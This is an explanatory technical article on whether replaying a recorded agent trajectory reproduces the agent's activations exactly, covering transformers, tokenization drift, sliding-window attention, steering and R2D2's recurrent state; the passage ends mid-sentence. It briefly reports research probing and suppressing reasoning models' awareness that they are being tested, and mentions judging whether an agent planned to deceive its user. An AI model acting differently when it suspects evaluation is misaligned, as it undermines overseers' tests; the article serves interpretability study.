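# When replaying a recorded trajectory exactly reproduces an agent's activations and when it does not

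## What an agent's activations depend on

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation from its environment, such as a screen image, a camera frame or the text returned by a software tool, and emits an action, such as a button press, a motor command or a message. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, the environment also sends back a reward, a number that scores the outcome. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this loop. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called its policy. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) defines a policy as a mapping from histories to action probabilities, where a history is the whole sequence of past actions and observations.

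A trajectory records the observations, actions and any rewards from one run, in order. In most current agents, a neural network computes the policy, and the activations are the numbers it computes between its inputs and its output. A trajectory does not contain the activations, but researchers want them because they can hold information that the actions do not yet show. For example, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether a language model would call a tool. The probes scored above 90% in all four pairings of model and benchmark before the model had written any of its reasoning.

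The researchers in that experiment collected the activations in a replay, not in the live run in which the model produced its text. They first generated the text with vLLM, a program that serves language models at high speed. They then ran each prompt and its continuation through the model in one pass, using hooks, small routines that copy activations out during the computation. This second pass is a replay because it puts a recorded trajectory through the network again without running an environment. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes the same two-pass protocol. The model generates up to 512 tokens (the word fragments that a language model takes as input and produces as output). It then processes the text in one pass under teacher forcing, which means that it receives the recorded tokens as input instead of choosing again.

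Fast serving software often makes it hard to record activations during the live run, which is one reason to replay the trajectory afterwards. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), users of the March 2026 vLLM package could not access activations without a plug-in. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that the ordinary hooks in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, slow the computation down and reach only the boundaries between a network's building blocks. If a graphics processor (GPU) produces activations faster than the link to main memory can transfer them, they also accumulate and eventually block the computation.

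Capturing activations during generation can also change the model's output. When Yu and colleagues placed hooks in a small language model running in 16-bit arithmetic, hooks at most positions left every bit of the output unchanged. Hooks on two of the quantities inside the attention layers changed the output because they stopped the compiler from merging neighbouring operations. Live capture is still possible. Yu and colleagues built a library that captures activations while reducing speed on offline batches by 0.4% to 6.8%, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents another system that records during generation without a second pass. But live capture requires researchers to decide in advance what to keep, whereas replay works on any layer of any old recording, provided someone still has the network.

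### Replaying and rerunning

Replay is different from a rerun, in which a researcher sends the recorded actions back to the environment and lets it generate the observations again. A rerun reproduces the original observations only if the environment is deterministic. *STORI* (2025) defines a deterministic environment as one where the current state and the action together fully determine the next state.

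Some environments meet the condition. The original Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software through which agents play its games, was deterministic too. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent could therefore score well by memorising one good sequence of actions. To prevent this, they introduced "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one. A simulator with random events can also repeat itself exactly if it generates them all from one stored seed. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator of network defence, works this way, and its observations and rewards repeat bit for bit.

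In other environments, runs given the same actions diverge quickly. Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *DSLE*, started the video game *Dark Souls: Remastered* ten times from the same saved state and sent the same cycle of four actions each time. The player's and opponent's health readings differed between runs by step 12, and the fights ended between steps 134 and 200. Agents that browse the web face a similar problem because pages and server responses change between runs (*Grounded Scaling*, 2026).

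These difficulties do not affect replay, because the network receives the observations from the record. Its activations are the same whether or not the game or website could produce those observations again.

### The general update

What, then, must a replay supply? Dong and colleagues write an agent's internal state as a function of its previous state, its last action, the new observation and a term for random draws. With the reward and the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) written out separately, the update becomes

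$$h_t = F(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, n_t;\ \text{weights}).$$

Here $h_t$ is all the activations at step $t$, including any that the network passes on to the next step. The observation is $o_t$, the previous action is $a_{t-1}$, the reward that followed that action is $r_{t-1}$, and any random draw inside the network is $n_t$. Few agents use every term. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, compares several ways of feeding the previous action into the update and cites well-known agents that seem to leave it out.

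Activations also depend on the order of arithmetic, which the formula doesn't show. Computers round after each operation, so the grouping of a sum can change its last digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds thousands of terms in every layer, and different software or hardware may group them differently.

Replay reproduces the activations to the last bit if both runs start from the same state, use the same weights, receive the same $o_t$, $a_{t-1}$, $r_{t-1}$ and $n_t$ at every step, and perform the same operations in the same order and precision. To prove this, let $h_t$ be the live activations and $h'_t$ the replayed ones. The runs start from the same state, so $h'_0 = h_0$. If $h'_{t-1} = h_{t-1}$ for some $t \geq 1$, then both runs apply the same $F$ to the same arguments at step $t$, so $h'_t = h_t$. By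 induction, the activations match at every step.

In *Retriever*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this argument for a more complicated system, a robot agent built from many modules that run at different rates. They fix the initial states, the outside inputs, the timing record and the logged random outputs, and they require every feedback loop to contain a delay. The single network above meets that last condition because $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$ and never on itself. They do not claim bitwise equality for GPU arithmetic, which is a good reason to list the order of arithmetic as a separate ingredient.

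*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the induction for two copies of a language model that generate text side by side. The copies also need synchronised random number generators, because each samples its own next token. A replay does not need this for action selection, because the draw that selects an action comes after $h_t$ and can influence later activations only through the action, which the trajectory records. Of the agent's random draws, only those inside the network, $n_t$, make its activations harder to recover.

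The proof also helps explain why a replay failed. At the first step where live and replayed activations differ, the previous state still matched, so the cause must be that step's inputs, random draw, weights or arithmetic (or, at step 1, the starting state). For example, R2D2, a game-playing agent with recurrent memory, produces the wrong activations when the replay starts without the right $h_{t-1}$. Qwen3-235B, a large language model, can receive identical tokens and still round differently. Omitting one of these does not always change the activations, however. If a network multiplies its reward input by zero, a replay without the rewards can still reproduce its activations.

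The inputs are easy to get wrong, because the replay must give the network what it received live, which may differ from what the log holds. In DSLE, the game delivers frames of 600 × 800 pixels, and the learning agents' software shrinks them to 84 × 84 for the network. Many Atari agents reduce each reward to its sign. Under sticky actions, the action the agent chose can differ from the one the game executed, and the replay needs whichever one went into the network.

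An agent's activations also depend on its weights. In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the text of recorded runs of GPT-5.6-sol, whose internals they could not access, through three open models, including Qwen3.6-27B. The activations they obtained from Qwen are those of Qwen reading another model's history. They are not live activations from either model, and they are not direct evidence of what GPT-5.6-sol computed. Replay through another network is still a legitimate method. Du and colleagues used these activations to derive an adjustment to Qwen's activations that raised its success rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 33.7% to 39.3%.

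### The simplest exact case

A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so the update simplifies to $h_t = F(o_t;\ \text{weights})$. Replay doesn't have to rebuild any state, and an error at one step cannot spread to the next. A researcher could replay the recorded observations in any order and still get the right activations for each.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) feeds the observations from recorded trajectories into a robot policy and collects the activations at every layer. Each observation consists of a camera image, readings of the robot's own joints and a written instruction. The policy outputs a chunk of several future actions at a time. If a robot carries out several of these actions before running the network again, replaying every recorded observation also yields activations for moments when the live network never ran. These are the activations the network would have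 computed if it had run at those moments.

Some policies with no internal memory receive a little history as part of the input. Machado and colleagues describe frame stacking, in which the agent's software joins the previous few frames to the newest one so that the network can detect which way things are moving. The Atari agents in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), for example, take in stacked frames as a 4 × 84 × 84 array. Replay remains exact, but only if the network gets the same stack. Atari agents commonly repeat each action for four or five frames before choosing the next, so four consecutive frames from a log of every frame would cover a much shorter stretch of play than the live stack did. The replay must also fill the stack the same way at the start of an episode, before enough frames exist.

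### Degrees of agreement

Replay can match a live run to three grades:

- **Bitwise identical:** every stored bit of the activations agrees.
- **Equal up to rounding:** both runs evaluate the same function on the same inputs, and only the rounding differs.
- **Approximate:** some input, state, weight or random draw differs, so even perfect arithmetic would leave a gap.

The second and third grades are separated by the cause of a difference, not its size, because a rounding difference can grow as it passes through many layers and a wrong input can have a tiny effect. The first grade also depends on how activations are stored. *The Geometry of Thought* saves them as 16-bit numbers, and two sets of 32-bit activations that differ slightly may become identical when saved this way.

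Three measures put a number on the gap. Relative distance is the length of the difference between two activation vectors, divided by the length of the live one:

$$\frac{\lVert h'_t - h_t \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}.$$

If the vector is (3, 4) in the live run and (3, 4.05) in the replay, the relative distance is 0.05/5, or 1%. Top-choice agreement is the share of steps at which both runs score the same action or token highest. The difference in outputs is the gap between the two runs' scores or probabilities. For example, if a probability is 0.64 in the live run and 0.63 in the replay, the difference is 0.01.

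These measures can disagree. Suppose the two best tokens have scores of 2.50 and 2.49. A change of 0.02 in one score can reverse their order, although the activations have hardly changed. If the scores were 2.50 and 1.35, the same change would not affect which token is chosen. A reversal is serious in free generation because the new token becomes part of the input and the rest of the text can diverge. Under teacher forcing, the recorded token is used as input regardless, so the reversal counts as one disagreement and does not change later inputs.

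### A one-unit example

A network with a single unit is enough to follow the whole process by hand. Schlegel and colleagues describe an "additive" update, in which the network takes a weighted sum of its previous state, the observation and the previous action, and then passes the result through a curved function. Leave out the curve, the reward and any random draw, and choose some simple weights:

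$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + o_t + 0.5\,a_{t-1}.$$

Let the state and the previous action both start at 0, and let the agent take action 1 when $h_t$ exceeds 2 and action 0 otherwise. The environment supplies the observations 1, 2 and 0. The live run goes as follows:

- Step 1: $h_1 = 0.8 \times 0 + 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$, so the agent takes action 0.
- Step 2: $h_2 = 0.8 \times 1 + 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.8$, so it takes action 1.
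- Step 3: $h_3 = 0.8 \times 2.8 + 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.74$, so it takes action 1 again.

The trajectory consists of the observations 1, 2, 0 and the actions 0, 1, 1. It does not include the unit's values, 1, 2.8 and 2.74. To replay the run, a researcher starts the unit at 0, feeds in each recorded observation along with the action recorded one step earlier, and gets the same three values. The relative distance is zero at every step, and if the computer adds the terms in the same order, the values match to the last bit. The replay does not use the rule about exceeding 2, so it would work equally well if the agent had chosen its actions at random.

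At step 3 the observation is 0, so all of $h_3$ comes from earlier steps. The carried state contributes 2.24 and the previous action contributes 0.5.

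## A language-model agent replayed from every token it read

A researcher replaying the one-unit network had to start at step 1 and work forward, because each value depended on the one before. A language-model agent carries far more numbers from step to step, but they are also determined by its inputs, which are all tokens. A program called a tokenizer converts text into a list of token IDs, each the number of a text fragment in a fixed vocabulary, and can convert the IDs back into text. The agent's instructions, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier messages enter the model as one such list. The model then computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the list and runs the model again.

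The observation and the previous action in the general update are therefore both tokens, and these agents usually have no reward input. Anyone with the weights and the full list of tokens can recompute the activations. The replay can process all the tokens at once, although the live run produced them one by one.

### Why one pass is enough

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token ID into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a position take in information from other positions. The layer computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at other positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. In models that generate text, attention is causal, which means that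 position $i$ can draw on positions 1 to $i$ and on nothing later. In symbols,

$$x_i^{\ell} = G_\ell\Big(x_i^{\ell-1},\ \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}^{\ell}\, v_j^{\ell}\Big).$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $v_j^{\ell}$ is the value at position $j$, and $w_{ij}^{\ell}$ is the weight position $i$ gives to position $j$. $G_\ell$ is the rest of the layer, which works on each position separately.

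In the live run, the software first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill) and stores every layer's keys and values in the KV cache. It then generates new tokens one at a time (decode). For each new token, every layer computes a query, key and value, reads the earlier keys and values from the cache, and adds the new key and value to it.

The activations form a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Decode fills the grid column by column, from the bottom layer to the top. A teacher-forced pass over the finished text fills it row by row, for all tokens at once. Both put the same numbers in each cell, as an argument one layer at a time shows:

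- Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on the token ID and its place in the list. The record fixes both, so the two procedures agree.
- Suppose they agree just below layer $\ell$ at positions 1 to $i$. Each key and value in layer $\ell$ comes from the vector at a single position, so the keys and values at positions 1 to $i$ agree, and so does the query at $i$.
- The weights, the average and the layer's output at position $i$ then agree too. The same reasoning carries over to the next layer, and so on to the top.

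The live run took its older keys and values from the cache instead of recomputing them. This doesn't change the activations, because with causal attention the cache entry for position $j$ depends only on tokens 1 to $j$. Without causal attention, a full pass would let token 3 alter the activations at token 2, which the live run computed before token 3 existed.

Du and colleagues depend on this property when they replay recorded text. They measure how highly the words of a recorded response rank in the model's state just before that response begins. The replay processes the response in the same pass, but the response can't affect that earlier state, because under causal attention a change at one position has no effect on any earlier position.

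The argument shows that both procedures evaluate the same function, so the replay is at least "equal up to rounding". Prefill and decode may still group their sums differently, as the section on Qwen3-235B explains. However, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports bitwise agreement between generation and training software for the small model Qwen3 1.7B. The argument also assumes that only tokens pass from one step to the next, which is not true of the transformers with hidden-state feedback discussed in a later section.

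Tokens also take up much less space than activations. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, has 64 layers, each of which outputs a vector of 5,120 numbers for every token. Storing these vectors at two bytes per number takes about 655 kilobytes per token, or roughly 66 gigabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens. The token IDs for the same run take 0.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

### Sampled outputs and the last token

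Language models usually sample their tokens at random, so a second run of the same agent tends to produce different text. This randomness doesn't affect a replay, because the record contains every token the live run sampled. If the model gives "open" a probability of 0.6 and "close" a probability of 0.3, and the live run samples "close", the replay takes "close" from the record instead of sampling again.

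*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning models that sometimes write that they suspect a test. The researchers used vLLM to generate text from QwQ-32B at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens but leaves plenty to chance. They then collected the activations by passing the text through the model in different software. Other researchers use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This makes it easier to generate the same text again, but a replay of saved tokens does not require it.

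A replay usually includes one final-layer vector that the live run never computed. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and the model generates $T$ more, the replay yields $P + T$ vectors from the final layer. *The Geometry of Thought* labels the vector at the last prompt token $h_0$ and the vector at the $t$-th generated token $h_t$. The model generates its first token from $h_0$, its second from $h_1$, and its last from $h_{T-1}$. Generation software normally stops there and does not run the network on the last token. The extra vector is therefore $h_T$, which the network would have computed if generation had continued for one more token.

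This affects one of the paper's experiments, which trains small networks to predict $h_T$ from $h_0$ and treats $h_T$ as the endpoint of the model's reasoning. The prediction task is still well defined, but its target is usually a state the model did not compute while answering. If the agent continues to another turn, the model does process that last token, as part of the next prompt.

### Two studies built on replay

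*The Geometry of Thought* generates text first and extracts states afterwards because the states that generation software returns are hard to match with the right tokens. Prefill returns states for the whole prompt, whereas each decode step returns them for one token. A single pass over the finished text returns one vector per token, in order. The paper used this method on more than 25,000 solutions by two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On legal tasks, capturing 95% of the variance in the start states took 501 dimensions for the smaller model and 274 for the larger. Those start states belong to the last prompt token, so errors in replaying the generated text would not affect this comparison. The paper's measurements along whole solutions depend on the full argument above.

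Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, call their method "generation-replay". They had eight open models each write solutions to the same 3,800 mathematics problems by greedy decoding, with up to 8,196 tokens per solution. They then ran the exact prompt and solution through the same model in one teacher-forced pass. They built a "signature" of each solution from three numbers for each part of the network: the average size of the activations over the reasoning tokens, their root-mean-square size, and the average size multiplied by a gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the probability of the recorded reasoning depends on that part's weights.

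Goudarzi and colleagues grouped the signatures without using any information about the problems. Two language models acting as judges found a shared solution approach in 77–82% of the groups, but in only 6–11% of control sets drawn from other groups. When the researchers asked for a different approach to the same problem, the signatures moved to a different group in seven of eight model conditions, while rewording the problem mostly left them in the same group.

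Goudarzi and colleagues describe the signature as a measure of the computation that the model actually executed. The layer-by-layer argument supports this, up to rounding, for the two numbers based on activations alone. The third number uses a gradient, which generation does not compute, so it measures a real property of the network and the text together but not an event in the live run. The gradient also depends on the whole solution, including words that the model had not yet written when it computed the early activations.

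### What happens to tokens in a chat log

All of this requires the exact token IDs, and many agents leave only a chat log, which stores the messages as text. An agent usually runs inside a harness, the software that manages its tools and builds its prompts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that the model's server receives such a run as separate calls, each with its own prompt. For each call, the server places the messages in a chat template, which adds markers to show where each message begins and who wrote it, and then encodes the result as tokens. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) traces a message written by the model through this process. The server turns the message's tokens into text, parses the text into structured data and returns the data to the harness. At the next turn, the harness sends the data back, and the server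 converts it to text and then to tokens again. The new tokens can differ from the old ones in several ways.

One cause is that most vocabularies allow the same word to be split into tokens in several ways. He and colleagues give the example of "having", which a model may generate as "h" and "aving" but the tokenizer may encode as "hav" and "ing". The text is identical, but the token IDs differ. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* described this problem in October 2025 and called it retokenization drift.

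Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often converting generated tokens to text and back changes their IDs. They generated 2,048 answers from each of four models in each of three settings. Changes were most common for the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, where 5.2% of answers changed in chat format and 4.1% without it. In every other combination of model and setting, at most 0.39% of answers changed. Changed tokens never made up more than 0.08% of the total.

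Special tokens cause a different kind of error. Models use reserved control tokens to mark, for example, the start of a new section of output. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes runs in which a model produced such a token in the wrong place and it ended up in the message text. When the server encoded the text again, it split the token into several ordinary ones, and no later step could recover the original.

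A program extracts the tool's name and arguments from each tool call and later writes them out again. According to vLLM, this can change spaces and formatting, and some parsers correct mistakes in the model's output. A replay from the corrected version would not reproduce the activations that followed the mistake. Dong and Qin built nine test cases in which a program rewrote a tool call, and the text changed in all nine. When they reapplied a chat template to six conversations, the text changed in four. They constructed these cases by hand, so the counts do not measure how often such changes happen in practice.

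The largest changes come from templates that delete text. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to use a command-line terminal, reports that templates remove the model's reasoning from all turns before the last user message. Its harness sends each new observation as a user message, so the template removes the earlier reasoning from the prompt at every step. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training such agents, also lists the loss of past reasoning as one way a rebuilt conversation can differ from what the model generated.

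As *T1* notes, even one wrong ID changes the context of every later token, so every later activation may differ. How much they differ is less clear. Dong and Qin split one random token in each answer, about one in 25, while Qwen2.5-0.5B was learning addition. This moved the training gradient 0.43 times as far as switching to a different batch of answers did. Gradients depend on activations, so the network must have computed something noticeably different. But Dong and Qin also cite earlier research in which models mostly answered questions well despite unusual splits. Neither result gives the relative distance between the activations, and a model can give the same answer with quite different activations.

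### Which version of the tokens to replay

The tokens an agent originally generated are the right ones to replay only when studying the call that generated them. Suppose an agent writes "having" as "h", "aving" in its first call, and the prompt for its second call splits the word into "hav", "ing". The live run computed activations for both versions, one in each call. A researcher should therefore replay the first prompt followed by "h", "aving" to study the first call, and the second prompt with "hav", "ing" to study the second.

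He et al. criticise training systems that put the original tokens back into later prompts. If the real prompt contained the re-encoded version, the model never received the resulting sequence, and its next response came from a different context. The same mistake would give the wrong activations in a replay. The error is larger when reasoning was deleted from the live prompts. A log that joins every turn into one long transcript, with all the reasoning in place, gives turn 10 a context containing thousands of words that the agent did not have at that point.

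The safest method is to replay each call separately with the prompt it received. A researcher can combine two calls in one pass only if the second call's prompt begins with the first call's prompt and response, token for token. Only 36% of He and colleagues' training runs with a coding agent formed a single unbroken sequence, and the average run broke into 2.4 sequences. Re-encoding caused some of the breaks, and others occurred when the harness summarised its history or started a helper agent.

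### Recording the exact tokens

Researchers can avoid most of this by saving the token IDs during the live run. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs of the prompt and the response along with the text. A logging program can store the IDs, and a harness that works only with text can ignore them.

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes a more thorough system, built to train Occamy-1.0, an agent for long office tasks that can involve hundreds of model calls. Every call passes through a proxy, a program between the harness and the model. The proxy stores the input token IDs, the sampled token IDs, the model version, and the call's place in the run. It also stores the probability of each sampled token when training requires it.

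The system also controls how the next prompt comes about. Let $P_t$ be the prompt tokens at turn $t$, $Y_t$ the tokens the model generates, and $D_t$ the new material that follows, such as a tool result. The rule is

$$P_{t+1} = \text{Append}(P_t,\, Y_t,\, D_t).$$

Only $D_t$ goes through the tokenizer. The earlier tokens stay unchanged, so there are never two versions of them, and one pass can replay many turns. LMSYS (2026) calls this "token-in-token-out", and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* states it as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded".

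When the harness has to shorten the history, by replacing it with a summary or cutting part of it, the Accio Team's system closes the current segment and starts a new one from the prompt the model receives. If a prompt changes without an explanation, the system keeps the run for inspection but excludes it from training. The Accio Team also restores the files and services an agent worked on, which it calls "state replay". State replay is useful for continuing a run, but recomputing activations requires only the tokens and the right model.

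The Accio Team designed its records for reinforcement learning, which requires the probability of each token in its original context. An interpretability researcher needs the same information to reproduce the agent's activations, and could use the stored probabilities to check the replay. If a recorded token had a probability of 0.30 in the live run and 0.02 in the replay, rounding is unlikely to explain the difference, and the researcher should look for a missing or altered token earlier in the sequence.

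### Rebuilding the tokens from saved text

For their QwQ-32B agents, Feng and colleagues had saved only the messages, the tool definitions, the model's reasoning and the number of input tokens the server reported at each turn. They put the messages back into the original template and restored earlier reasoning where the template had kept it. When several reconstructions were possible, they chose the one whose token count matched the recorded number. For the single-turn runs of OLMo 3, another model family, they also required the prompt's token count to match exactly.

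Comparing token counts catches the worst errors, such as a missing block of reasoning or a forgotten tool definition, which would change the count by dozens or hundreds of tokens. But matching counts don't prove that the IDs are right. "HAVING" is two tokens long whether it is split into "H" and "AVING" or "HAV" and "ING". In Dong and Qin's test, 65 of the 274 places where re-encoding changed the tokens (about 24%) had the same number of tokens before and after. A split in one place can also offset a merge in another, leaving the total unchanged.

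The count covers only the input to each turn, so it also leaves out the reasoning that followed, which is where Feng and colleagues collected activations. They added this reasoning as text, so the tokenizer may have split some words differently than the model did. At the highest rate that Dong and Qin observed, about eight tokens would change in a reasoning text of 10,000, although QwQ-32B may behave differently from the models they tested.

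A handful of such tokens probably matters little to Feng and colleagues' main result, because they averaged over many tokens and many runs. They looked for neurons, single numbers inside a layer, whose average activation differed in sentences that mention a test. A claim about the activation at one particular word would be more vulnerable, so it would be better to have the saved IDs and compare them one by one.

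### Why a recent stretch of tokens may not be enough

A researcher interested in the end of a long run may want to replay only that part to save compute, but leaving out the earlier tokens can change the activations. This is clear with ordinary causal attention, where every position can attend to all earlier ones. It is easier to miss with sliding-window attention, where each position attends only to itself and a fixed number of the positions just before it. The live software can then delete old entries from the KV cache, so it may seem reasonable to omit the old tokens from the replay too.

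A small network with two layers and a window of two shows why this fails. In each layer, every position averages its own value with the one before it. The three tokens enter as 8, 4 and 2, and the first keeps its value because it has no predecessor.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 1, live run | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Layer 2, live run | 8 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Layer 1, replay of tokens 2 and 3 | – | 4 | 3 |
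| Layer 2, replay of tokens 2 and 3 | – | 4 | 3.5 |

In the live run, layer 2 at token 3 averages the layer-1 results at tokens 2 and 3, 6 and 3, to get 4.5. Token 1 is outside the window, but it contributed to the 6 at token 2. A replay of tokens 2 and 3 alone computes 4 instead of that 6, so layer 2 at token 3 becomes 3.5, a relative distance of 1/4.5, or 22%. Layer 1 at token 3 is still correct, so a researcher who checked only that value would miss the error.

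With a window of $w$ tokens, each layer extends the network's reach by $w-1$ tokens, so the top layer of a network with $L$ layers can depend on as many as $L(w-1)$ earlier tokens. This is 2 in the example and 131,040 in a model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096. If any layer has no window, that layer and those above it can depend on every earlier token.

The replay should therefore include all the tokens but keep the attention window. With ordinary attention, layer 1 at token 3 would average 8, 4 and 2 to get about 4.67, but the live value was 3.

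If the harness instead removed token 1 and the server processed the shortened prompt from scratch, the live run never computed the 6 at token 2. The correct value in layer 2 at token 3 is then 3.5, and a replay with the full history would give the wrong value. A researcher therefore has to know whether the software dropped an old cache entry after using it or dropped the text before the model received it.

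### Replaying through a different model

The layer-by-layer argument also holds only if both runs use the same weights, so an earlier or later version of the same model counts as a different model. Feng and colleagues compared three training stages of OLMo 3 and had each version write its own text instead of using one version's text for all three.

Du and colleagues' method, REVEAL, deliberately processes an agent's text with models other than the one that wrote it. These open models, called observers, read text from GPT-5.6-sol. They cannot receive its token IDs because each has its own vocabulary, so the researchers mark corresponding places in the text, such as the end of a response or the point just before the next one, and find the matching token in each model.

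Du and colleagues then asked whether different observers respond to the same text in similar ways. For every turn, they calculated how an observer's state changed between the end of one response and the point just before the next, after the new tool output had arrived. The observers were largely consistent in whether successive changes pointed in similar directions. After the researchers removed differences between tasks, the correlations between observers ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 on command-line tasks and from 0.71 to 0.84 on hard exam questions. The observers were much less consistent in how large the changes were.

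The size of a change therefore depends mostly on the observer. The pattern of directions is more stable across observers, but the correlations don't establish that GPT-5.6-sol had the same pattern inside it. All the observers received the same text, and a text in which one error message follows another could shift any competent model's activations in a similar direction each time. GPT-5.6-sol might well have responded the same way, but nobody measured it. To test this directly, researchers would need a source model with open weights, so that they could replay its text through both the source and the observers and compare the activations.

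This matters little for Du and colleagues' aim of improving the open models, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who used an observer to decide, for example, whether the original agent was planning to deceive its user.

### Steering has to be repeated

Researchers sometimes change a model's activations while it runs, a technique called steering. Replaying the text without the same changes gives different activations, even if every token is right.

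Feng and colleagues measured such a difference directly in 262 passages where QwQ-32B had written that it might be undergoing a test. They replayed the same tokens from each passage with and without 30,000 selected neurons held at fixed values. Fixing these neurons lowered the score from a probe for awareness of testing by 4.09 on average, while fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 0.48.

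To replay a steered run, a researcher must apply the same steering at the same layers, positions and strength. Feng and colleagues steered every token during both prefill and decode. If a replay steered only the generated tokens, the prompt's keys and values would be wrong, and the error would reach the generated tokens through attention.

REVEAL steers in a more limited way. Before each response, it adds a fixed vector to the activations of the prompt's last token at one layer, then generates the response without further steering. For Qwen3.6-27B on command-line tasks, the layer is 40. The added vector changes that token's keys and values in the layers above, which every token of the response can attend to.

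In an agent with many turns, the correct replay depends on how the server handles its cache. Suppose REVEAL has steered the last prompt token of turn 1, and turn 2 begins. If the server processes the whole conversation again, that token is now in the middle of the prompt and REVEAL does not steer it, so the first steering affects turn 2 only through the words the agent wrote. If the server reuses its cache, the altered keys and values continue to influence turn 2. The tokens could be identical in both cases, so a correct replay would also require a record of which cache entries the server kept.

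## R2D2: a game-playing agent with recurrent memory

A researcher who has every token can recompute a transformer's KV cache, and can recompute a recurrent network's state if the recording goes back to the last time the agent reset it. Recordings of game-playing agents often start later, because the training software cuts play into short pieces. Replaying a piece from the middle of a game requires the network's state at the start of that piece, which the recorded observations, actions and rewards do not include.

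### What an LSTM carries

The recurrent part of many game-playing agents is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It carries two vectors from each step to the next, a cell state $c_t$ and an output $y_t$. In slightly different notation, Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, give the update as

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad y_t = g_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network computes $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $z_t$ from the current input and the previous output $y_{t-1}$. The first three are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new material $z_t$ enters, and the output gate $g_t$ sets how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives. If an entry's forget gate is 0.9 and its input gate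 is 0, a cell value of 2 becomes 1.8.

A replay that starts mid-game needs both the cell state $c_{t-1}$, which enters the sum that updates the cell, and the output $y_{t-1}$, which enters the gates. A log of the LSTM's outputs alone would not be enough, because the output gate can make an output small even when the cell value is large.

In the one-unit network, the live values were 1, 2.8 and 2.74. If the recording begins at step 2 and the replay starts from 0 instead of the carried state of 1, the replay computes 2 at step 2 and 2.1 at step 3, although every observation and action it receives is correct. The value at step 2 then falls below the agent's threshold, so it would have led to action 0 instead of action 1.

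### Three ways to start in the middle

Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this problem in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019) while building R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN). R2D2 was the first agent to exceed human-level performance in 52 of the 57 games in a standard Atari set. Later agents have passed its scores, but the paper's experiments on starting states are still useful.

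For each possible action, R2D2 computes a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward from taking it. During training, 256 copies of the agent, called actors, played in parallel and sent their recordings to a store called the replay buffer. A separate program, the learner, drew recordings from the buffer, ran the network over them and adjusted the weights. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this experience replay. It runs a recording through newer weights than the actor had when it played, whereas interpretability researchers usually replay a recording through the same weights that produced it.

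Each recording covered 80 steps, and most began partway through a game. Kapturowski and colleagues compared several ways to supply the missing state:

- **Zero state:** the learner sets the LSTM's state to zero at the start of the recording.
- **Stored state:** the actor saves its state along with the recording, and the learner starts from that.
- **Burn-in:** the learner first runs the network over 20 or 40 earlier steps, without training on them, and uses the state it reaches. The burn-in itself can start from a zero state or a stored one.

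A simpler option is to replay every game from its beginning. Kapturowski and colleagues decided against it because games vary in length and neighbouring steps resemble each other, which makes training less stable. Both objections concern training, so they don't apply to a researcher who has the full recording and only wants the activations.

### How far the Q-values moved

To compare the methods, Kapturowski and colleagues measured a Q-value discrepancy. Let $h_{t+i}$ be the state that the actor had at some step of the recording, and let $h'_{t+i}$ be the state that the learner reaches at the same step. Let $q(h;\theta_{\text{new}})$ be the list of Q-values that the learner's newer weights produce from a state $h$. The discrepancy is

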